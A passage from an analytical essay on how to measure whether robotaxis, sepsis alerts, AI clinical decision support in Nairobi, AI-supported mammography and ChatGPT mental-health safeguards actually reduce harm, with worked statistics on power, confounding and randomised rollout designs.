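| Robotaxis' share of miles | Deaths in each period | Time to reach that number in Los Angeles | Injury crashes in each period | Time to reach that number in Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 190,000 | 175 years | 230,000 | 2.7 years |
| 5% | 7,700 | 7 years | 9,300 | 6 weeks |
| 20% | 480 | 5 months | 580 | 3 days |

Waymo accounts for far less than 1% of driving in Los Angeles. It had driven 67.1 million miles there by the end of June 2026, up from the 51.8 million it reported for the end of March. The 15.3 million miles it added in those three months were 0.07% of all driving in the area. Even if every one of them replaced a human-driven mile, and Waymo's death rate was 90% lower than that of human drivers, driving at that volume would prevent about two deaths every three years. Jang's breakdown of the mileage up to December implies that Waymo drove about 13.9 million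 miles in the previous quarter, so its quarterly mileage grew by about 10%. At that pace, it would take another seven years to reach 1% of driving.

Robotaxis may replace miles that are more dangerous than average. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, found that human crash rates are 1.41 to 1.71 times as high when adjusted to match the places and hours in which Waymo drives. If robotaxis do replace these more dangerous miles, replacing 1% of a city's miles could remove the driving behind 1.4% to 1.7% of its crashes, and a study would need only a third to a half as many deaths to detect the effect. Collecting that many deaths in Los Angeles would still take at least 60 years.

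The times in the table account for chance but not for anything else that changes between the two periods. Three days of crashes couldn't show the effect of robotaxis, because rain or a holiday weekend would change the count more than robotaxis would. Comparing Los Angeles with other cities helps, but crash counts in different cities also diverge for unrelated reasons. If the gap between Los Angeles and its comparison cities typically shifts by 3% a year, a study of robotaxis in Los Angeles alone could reliably detect only a fall of at least about 8%, however many crashes it counted. Robotaxis would have to drive about 10% of the city's miles to reduce injury crashes by that much.

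A null result at today's scale would therefore be almost no evidence against robotaxis. But their small share of driving also makes it hard to defend them as a way to reduce a city's deaths soon. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, argues that many other measures would do more for road safety even if robotaxis prove safer.

### A model without drunk drivers

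In October 2026 Waymo published a study of how many fatal crashes would be avoided if nobody drove while impaired. Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), which had worked with Uber on its 2015 report, supported the research. MADD (2025) had announced a partnership with Waymo and the motoring organisation AAA in December 2025.

According to MATR's *Waymo Study Shows Removing Drunk Drivers Cuts Fatal Crashes Significantly* (2026), researchers examined 2023 fatal crashes in the 50 most populous US urban areas and used a model to estimate how many miles sober and impaired drivers had driven. Excluding impaired drivers lowered the fatal-crash rate by 23% on average, with reductions ranging from 13% in Minneapolis to 31% in Houston.

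The average is below the 30% or more of traffic deaths that involve alcohol. One likely reason is that sober people also crash, especially at night, when their risk is nearly four times as high. Suppose impaired drivers are in 30% of fatal crashes and drive 3% of the miles. Sober drivers then have the other 70% of crashes on 97% of the miles, a rate of 0.72 relative to the average. If sober people drove the impaired drivers' miles at the same late hours, with three times their usual risk, they would cause some of the crashes again:

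30% − (3% × 3 × 0.72) = 23.5%

MATR also reports that 77% of fatal crashes involved impairment, speeding, or someone without a seat belt or helmet, but that human behaviour was the only cause in 8.2%. Many crashes have other causes too, such as a badly designed road, so keeping drivers sober would not prevent all of them.

The 23% is a projection rather than an estimate of an effect, because no city has removed its impaired drivers. Waymo's researchers started with actual crashes and calculated how many would remain under assumed conditions. Their result depends on the modelled mileage and on the assumption that sober drivers would crash at the same rate as they do now if there were no drunk drivers on the road.

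The projection also leaves out how many drunk drivers would use the service, the question that divided researchers in the ride-hailing dispute. If robotaxis replaced 5% of impaired driving with sober driving, the model implies that fatal crashes would fall by only about 1.2%. In Los Angeles that would mean around 13 fewer deaths a year, but the city's count typically differs by about 47 from one year to the next by chance alone. The projection is useful for identifying cities where replacing drunk drivers could save the most lives, such as Houston, but it cannot show that robotaxis have saved any.

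### What a city-level study would need

Shen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wang and others that used city-level data and found more crashes among ordinary vehicles after automated ones arrived. Wang's team attributed the increase to disrupted traffic and to human drivers who took more risks because they expected the roads to be safer. Waymo's per-mile comparison would miss this kind of harm. But a small fleet is unlikely to cause a large citywide increase. If robotaxis drove 1% of a city's miles and raised its crashes by 5%, each robotaxi mile would have to cause five times as many crashes among other vehicles as an average driver has per mile.

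To detect both the benefit and any such harm, a study should count every injury crash in an area, whether or not a robotaxi was involved. Researchers would also need robotaxi mileage by neighbourhood and hour, with miles driven without passengers shown separately. California publishes monthly totals for each company, but the companies have had most of the other details redacted as confidential.

Neighbourhood data would make an effect much easier to detect, because robotaxis concentrate in certain places. In a group of central districts where they drive 5% of the miles, a comparison would need about 9,300 injury crashes in each period, compared with 230,000 where they drive 1%. The study should also include the surrounding streets, since robotaxis waiting for requests just outside a district could move crashes there.

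The best comparison would come from a company that expanded in random order. Suppose it divides the areas it plans to enter into 100 zones and picks 50 by lottery to get the service a year before the rest. If each zone's injury-crash count changes by about 10% a year relative to the others for unrelated reasons, the standard error of the estimated effect is:

10% × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 2%

The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 5.6%. To cause a drop that large, robotaxis would need to drive about 7% of the miles in the zones that got them early. Because those zones would be chosen at random, busy nightlife or a faster economic recovery would not systematically affect which zones went first.

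A temporary shutdown is a poorer way to test what happens when robotaxis leave the streets and return. Waymo suspended its service in Los Angeles in June 2025 because of civil unrest, which probably changed traffic and policing far more than the absence of a small fleet did.

A separate experiment could measure which trips robotaxis replace. A company could give free rides to randomly chosen residents and ask them and a control group to record all their trips for a month, including trips by train, by bicycle and on foot. A few thousand people might be enough, because trips are far more common than crashes. Combined with crash rates per mile, these records would give a much better forecast for a city than assuming that every robotaxi mile replaces a human-driven one.

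Researchers should preregister any such study. In July, Waymo (2026) published human fatal-crash rates by city, type of road and hour, before its own fleet had driven far enough for a comparison. Publishing the benchmark early makes it harder to choose a flattering one later, if Waymo still uses it once it has enough data.

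## Testing medical AI and chatbot safeguards with staged and randomised releases

Hospitals and software companies can test a new tool more easily than a robotaxi operator can, because they can decide by lottery who gets it first, and hospitals already record what happens to each patient. But some of the best-known evidence that AI saves patients' lives comes from studies of sepsis without random assignment. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that kills about 11 million people a year. Early treatment helps, so many hospitals use software that scans patients' records and alerts staff to possible cases.

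### Quick and slow responses to the same alert

In 2022 Roy Adams and colleagues published a five-hospital study of TREWS, an alert system from Johns Hopkins University. They focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the software had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients were less likely to die if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* gives the difference as 3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), or 18.7% in relative terms.

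TREWS flagged all of these patients, so the study compares quick responses with slow ones, not hospitals that have TREWS with hospitals that don't.

Staffing could explain much of the difference. As Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* notes, patients who waited longer may have had a smaller or overwhelmed care team, which could affect their survival with or without an alert. Suppose half of the patients arrive when staff are overstretched, and 20% of them die, compared with 12% of the rest, however quickly staff confirm the alert. If staff quickly confirm 80% of alerts on normal shifts but only 40% on overstretched ones, 14.7% of the patients with a quick confirmation die, compared with 18.0% of the others. The gap is 3.3 points, as in the TREWS study, but in this example it comes entirely from staffing.

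Severity can bias the comparison in either direction. Staff respond at once to patients who are obviously very ill, which makes quick confirmation look less useful. Patients with confusing symptoms may get both a late confirmation and the wrong treatment, which makes quick confirmation look more useful. Adams and colleagues adjusted for severity and describe their result as an association. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, less carefully calls the study a "trial" that showed reduced mortality.

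The same commentary gives an example of why a model's accuracy is poor evidence that it helps patients. The Epic Sepsis Model, which many hospitals use, had a reported accuracy of 87%, but it relied largely on signs that staff were already worried. Its accuracy fell to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

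### A death rate that was supposed to rise

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied COMPOSER, a model that predicts sepsis, which two emergency departments in San Diego began using in December 2022. Its alerts go to nurses, who decide whether to call a doctor. Among patients with sepsis, 10.3% died in hospital before the launch and 9.5% in the five months after it. With 5,065 patients before and 1,152 after, the standard error of that difference is about 1 point, so the fall of 0.8 points could easily be due to chance.

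Yet Boussina and colleagues report a significant reduction of 1.9 percentage points (0.3 to 3.5), or 22 lives. This is larger than the observed fall because they compared the actual death rate with a prediction of what it would have been without COMPOSER. Their statistical model, based on earlier trends and patients' characteristics, predicted a rise to 11.4%. More than half of the estimated benefit is therefore a predicted increase that never happened. The prediction could be right, since sepsis may be deadlier in winter, but both departments used COMPOSER, so there was no department without it to check the prediction against. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

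The number of patients who met the definition of sepsis also rose, from 7.2 a day to 7.9. An alert could cause this by prompting staff to test and treat milder infections, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone. Deaths per day hardly changed, from about 0.74 to 0.75. Patients had similar severity scores in both periods, which suggests that the alert didn't just add milder cases, but a comparison group would have tested this much better.

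*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes two randomised trials that avoid these problems but provide less evidence about deaths. In one, with 598 emergency patients, an alert cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (a median of 24.1 days, compared with 22.5). The system also notified a pharmacist automatically, so the trial can't show how much the prediction itself contributed. In the other, at a Thai hospital, an alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, though the median wait fell by only four minutes.

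### Four ways to randomise a release

Anyone who controls a release can choose between several randomised designs:

| Design | What the lottery decides | What it estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual randomisation | Which people get the tool | Average effect of offering it to a person | Spillover between people |
| Randomisation by clinic | Which clinics get the tool | Average effect of offering it to a whole clinic | Needs many clinics |
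| Stepped release | The order in which clinics get it | Average effect during the rollout | No comparison group at the end |
| Random encouragement | Who gets a reminder or an offer | Effect of using it, for people whom the reminder persuades | Needs a very large sample |

In the first two designs, researchers estimate the tool's effect by taking the average outcome in the group with the tool and subtracting the average in the group without it. They count everyone in the group the lottery assigned them to, even people who ignored the tool, an approach called intention to treat. Sorting people by how they responded would bring back the problem with the TREWS study.

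Randomising whole clinics, or clinicians with all their patients, costs precision because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. The variance of the estimate grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ is the correlation between outcomes for patients of the same clinician. With 90 patients per clinician and a correlation of 0.006, the design effect is about 1.5, so 9,000 patients provide about as much information as 6,000 independent ones.

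Encouragement is useful when a company can't or shouldn't force anyone to use a tool. Suppose it reminds a random half of its users that a safety feature exists. Use is 50% in that half and 20% in the other, and 1.7% of the reminded users come to harm, compared with 2.0% of the rest:

effect of use = (1.7% − 2.0%) / (50% − 20%) = −1 percentage point

This is the average effect on people who use the feature because of the reminder. The estimate is valid only if the reminder changes nothing else, so a message that also urges people to see a doctor would make it invalid. Because the reminder changes the behaviour of only 30% of people, the company needs about 11 times as many users as it would if it could assign use directly.

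To find out whether faster confirmation of TREWS alerts saves lives, a hospital could choose a random half of its alerts and page a second nurse whenever nobody responded to one of them within 30 minutes. It could then compare deaths among all the patients in each half.

Spillover can bias all of these designs, just as it can bias a comparison between neighbouring cities. If clinicians without the tool learn from colleagues who have it, the trial understates the benefit. If an alert draws nurses away from patients without one, those patients do worse and the alert looks better than it is. Randomising by clinic keeps the groups apart. To measure the spillover, researchers can give the tool to a quarter of the staff in some clinics and three quarters in others, then compare the staff without it in the two sets of clinics.

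### Switching on an alert ward by ward

The SCREEN trial used a stepped release to test a sepsis alert on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. The trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, divides it into ten two-month periods. In the first, the software ran on every ward but hid its alerts from staff. In each later period, five more wards, chosen at random, began to see the alerts, until all 45 had them. The alert used a simple scoring rule instead of machine learning, but the same design would work for an AI system.

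The results appeared in *JAMA* in 2024 as *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*. Significantly fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days when staff could see the alerts, according to Patient Safety Learning (2024). This is much better evidence than the studies of TREWS and COMPOSER, because neither staff nor patients influenced which wards had the alert in a given month.

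The trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, so the pandemic began when most wards still had no visible alert. A before-and-after study might have wrongly attributed COVID-19 deaths to the alert. Comparing wards in the same months removes any effect common to all of them. But *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* notes that the hospitals turned some wards over to COVID-19 patients during the trial. With only 45 wards, random assignment may not spread such changes evenly.

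Randomising the order of a staggered launch doesn't fix the negative-weights problem. If staff get better at using an alert over time, researchers should still compare wards that have just received it only with wards that don't have it yet.

### AI Consult and the quality of care in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a supervised internship see most of the patients. Its AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during a visit. A green tick means the tool found nothing of concern, and a yellow bell marks advice. A red pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, warns of a serious problem.

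Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits during a rollout from January to April 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the others, it ran in "shadow mode" and recorded its alerts without showing them. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits:

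| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult (95% confidence interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% (22% to 41%) | 11 |
| Tests | 10% (1% to 19%) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 14 |

These figures imply that the doctors found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without AI Consult. Two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. That disagreement wouldn't favour either group, but the raters' reliance on written notes might favour the AI Consult group. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so they could get better ratings for the same decisions.

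The estimates also include the effect of coaching. In the first month, when Penda had given clinicians only initial training, treatment errors fell by 4.3%, with an interval from an 11% fall to a 3% rise. Managers then coached the clinicians who had the tool and told them how they ranked in acting on its warnings. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the control group. A clinic that only installed the software might get a result closer to the first month's.

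Korom and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grade the visits. Its grades showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, about 70% larger than the 12.7% reduction the doctors found. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, so the paper deserves credit for leading with the doctors' lower figure. Many companies now use their own models to grade their products, and this result suggests that those grades can be too generous.

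Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of the patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference is not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

### Better notes, but were the patients healthier?

The main outcome in a second trial was patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. They counted "treatment failures" within 14 days, such as unresolved symptoms that brought a patient back, an unplanned transfer to more advanced care, a missed diagnosis or a death. A panel of family doctors judged each case without knowing whether the clinician had used AI Consult.

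Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval 45% lower to 8% higher). NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a non-significant "23% decrease in treatment failures", without mentioning that the group with the tool had slightly more failures.

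The adjustment probably changed the direction of the result because the two groups attended different clinics. At the busiest, Zimmerman, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. Suppose treatment normally fails for 3% of patients at one clinic and 1% at another, and the tool cuts both rates by a fifth. If three quarters of the patients with the tool attend the first clinic, and three quarters of those without it attend the second, the overall rates are:

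with the tool: 0.75 × 2.4% + 0.25 × 0.8% = 2.0%

without it: 0.25 × 3% + 0.75 × 1% = 1.5%

The tool helps at both clinics but looks harmful overall, so it makes sense to adjust for the clinic. Randomising within each clinic, as Penda had done in the first rollout, would have made the result less dependent on that adjustment.

The trial was also too small to detect a realistic benefit. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. If AI Consult prevents about 15% of errors, and failures fall by the same share, the failure rate would drop only from 2.0% to 1.7%. Detecting that with 80% power would take about 95,000 patients, allowing for the design effect of 1.5 that the researchers assumed. One of the researchers, Bilal Mateen, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

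Spillover may have hidden part of the effect, because clinicians in the two groups worked in the same buildings and could discuss cases. Earlier use of the tool may also have hidden some of it. The first rollout ended on 18 April 2025 and the trial began enrolling patients four days later, so some clinicians in the control group had probably just spent 11 weeks with AI Consult. Korom and colleagues had found that users learned to avoid mistakes before any warning appeared. Over the rollout, the share of visits in which the tool's first check raised a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. If that habit lasted, the control group was already benefiting from the tool.

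The notes were again better with AI Consult, and the odds that a reviewer considered the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher. But the researchers found little sign that specific decisions improved. Among patients with a fever, 42% received correct antibiotic treatment with the tool and 46% without it, and new diagnoses of high blood pressure were no more common with the tool. Some of these groups are small, so the tool may still have helped. So far, the evidence that AI Consult improves clinicians' notes is much stronger than the evidence that it improves patients' health.

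Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial could not detect rare harms, although the paper's abstract and the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* both call the tool safe. Reviewers linked none of the deaths or hospital admissions to the tool, and they found only 4% of the 1,000 red-alert messages they checked to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. But there were so few deaths and admissions that the confidence interval for their odds runs from 70% lower to 94% higher with the tool.

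### A randomised trial of breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists usually read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could reduce that work without missing more cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that researchers randomised 105,915 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the software's score for each mammogram determined whether one or two radiologists read it. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

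Individual randomisation suits screening because radiologists read each woman's images separately. Some spillover is still possible, since a radiologist who learns from the software's marks may also do better on images without them.

The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, sometimes after a mammogram has missed them. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 cancers compared with 93. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial does not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

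MASAI was not designed to show that. It was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The new method passed this test on the rate of interval cancers, while radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. This supports the useful claim that the method can save radiologists a lot of time without a large increase in missed cancers.

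Screening with AI also detected more cancers, at 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 without it. The detection rate is a weaker proxy for saving lives, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Random groups of this size should have started with nearly the same number of cancers, but the total detected at screening or in the interval afterwards was 7.95 per 1,000 with AI and 6.76 without it. Either AI found cancers early that would otherwise have appeared after the study period, or it found some that didn't need treatment. The European review favours the first explanation, because most of the additional cancers were small but invasive.

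The same uncertainty affects sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught. It was 73.8% without AI, according to epocrates, and 6.7 points higher with it. But the additional detections would have raised sensitivity to about 78% even if interval cancers had not fallen. A later comparison of advanced cancers or deaths would show much more clearly whether women benefited.

### What "65% fewer" unsafe replies measures

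Chatbot safeguards have a longer chain between the product and the harm. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company announced that an update had reduced replies that fell short of its "desired behavior" by 65–80%. It had worked with more than 170 mental health experts. For conversations about suicide and self-harm, several figures describe the improvement:

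| Measure | Before | After | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal estimate | – | – | 65% |
| Replies that passed tests on suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% |
| Replies that passed tests on self-harm intent | 87.4% | 93.3% | 47% |
| Clinicians' review of difficult cases, compared with the older GPT-4o | – | – | 52% |

The first and last rows come from KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm*, and the second from The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The third comes from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which warns that error rates in its tests are "not representative of average production traffic". All four figures point to an improvement, but its size depends on the test cases, the older model used for comparison and who grades the responses.

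None of them counts injuries. For a given number of conversations:

injuries prevented = conversations × fall in the share of bad replies × extra injuries per bad reply

OpenAI has evidence on the first two terms. MedBound Times' *Over a Million ChatGPT Users Discuss Suicide Each Week, Reveals OpenAI Report* gives OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. But nobody knows the last term, how much a bad reply raises the chance of a suicide attempt. If it raises the chance a lot, the update could have saved many lives. If a single reply rarely affects people, the update prevented few injuries. A safeguard could also backfire if people who dislike being told to call a hotline stop talking about their plans or move to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's records would then show an improvement because they would not include the conversations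 that ended badly.

Averages over single replies can also miss danger that builds up slowly. In 2026 OpenAI introduced "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time, starting with self-harm and harm to others. It also evaluated these through internal testing. Better recognition is a sensible goal, but the Penda trials show that a response can be rated well without measurably changing someone's health.

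### A trial of chatbot use and loneliness

Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came closer to measuring effects on people in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The participants sent more than 300,000 messages. The researchers measured their loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

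People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the trial. But the researchers randomised the kind of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use, so the link may arise because lonely people talk to a chatbot more. Uber's trip counts have the same weakness, since users decided how much to use the product. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so researchers can use it to compare voice with text but can't tell from it whether ChatGPT makes people lonelier than they would have been without it.

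Randomly encouraging some people to use a chatbot less would address both problems. But loneliness questionnaires measure a proxy for serious harm, and a four-week trial with 981 people is far too small to study suicide attempts.

A large developer has enough users for such a study. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people who show signs of suicidal planning attempts suicide in the following month, and a new safeguard reduces that by 20%. A trial would need about 700,000 of these users, fewer than OpenAI estimates it has in a week. But the developer doesn't know what happens after a conversation ends. It would have to ask users for permission to contact them later, or let independent researchers link consenting users' accounts to hospital records. People who agree may differ from those who don't, so the result might not apply to everyone.

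### When is it right to withhold a safeguard?

A control group is easiest to defend when experts don't know whether the new tool helps, and when people without it still get the best care already available. MASAI met both conditions, since two radiologists read the mammograms of women in the control group, as usual. In the second Penda trial, patients and clinicians gave written consent, and an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping. For Penda's first rollout, an ethics committee required no additional consent, because the study did not change the care patients would have received anyway.

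Hidden alerts are harder to accept. In shadow mode, a tool may record that a patient is in danger without alerting the clinician. The patient is no worse off than before the tool existed, but if researchers already have good evidence that the warnings save lives, they should show them to all clinicians.

The same reasoning applies to chatbots. A developer shouldn't leave some suicidal users with replies it believes are dangerous just to measure the difference. A company that tells the public its safeguard already protects people can hardly justify a control group by saying it doesn't know whether the safeguard works. It can still compare two versions that experts consider equally reasonable, such as showing a crisis line immediately or first asking whether the person is safe. If a safeguard activates above a certain risk score, the company could also randomise only the cases near that score,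 where intervening might be helpful or intrusive.

If a release has to be gradual anyway, for instance because engineers need to watch for faults, a company can learn from it by randomising the order in which accounts get the safeguard. Suppose the company adds a randomly chosen tenth of its accounts each week. For nine weeks, some accounts have the safeguard and others don't. The information from each week is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of accounts with the safeguard. Over the nine weeks, the company gets 73% of the information it would get by withholding the safeguard from a fixed half of accounts for the same time.

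Over those nine weeks, the stepped release leaves half of the accounts without the safeguard on average, the same as the fixed design. Its advantage is that choosing the order by lottery adds no delay if the company was going to take nine weeks anyway. If the release could safely reach everyone on the first day, slowing it down withholds the safeguard from some accounts and needs the same justification as any other control group.
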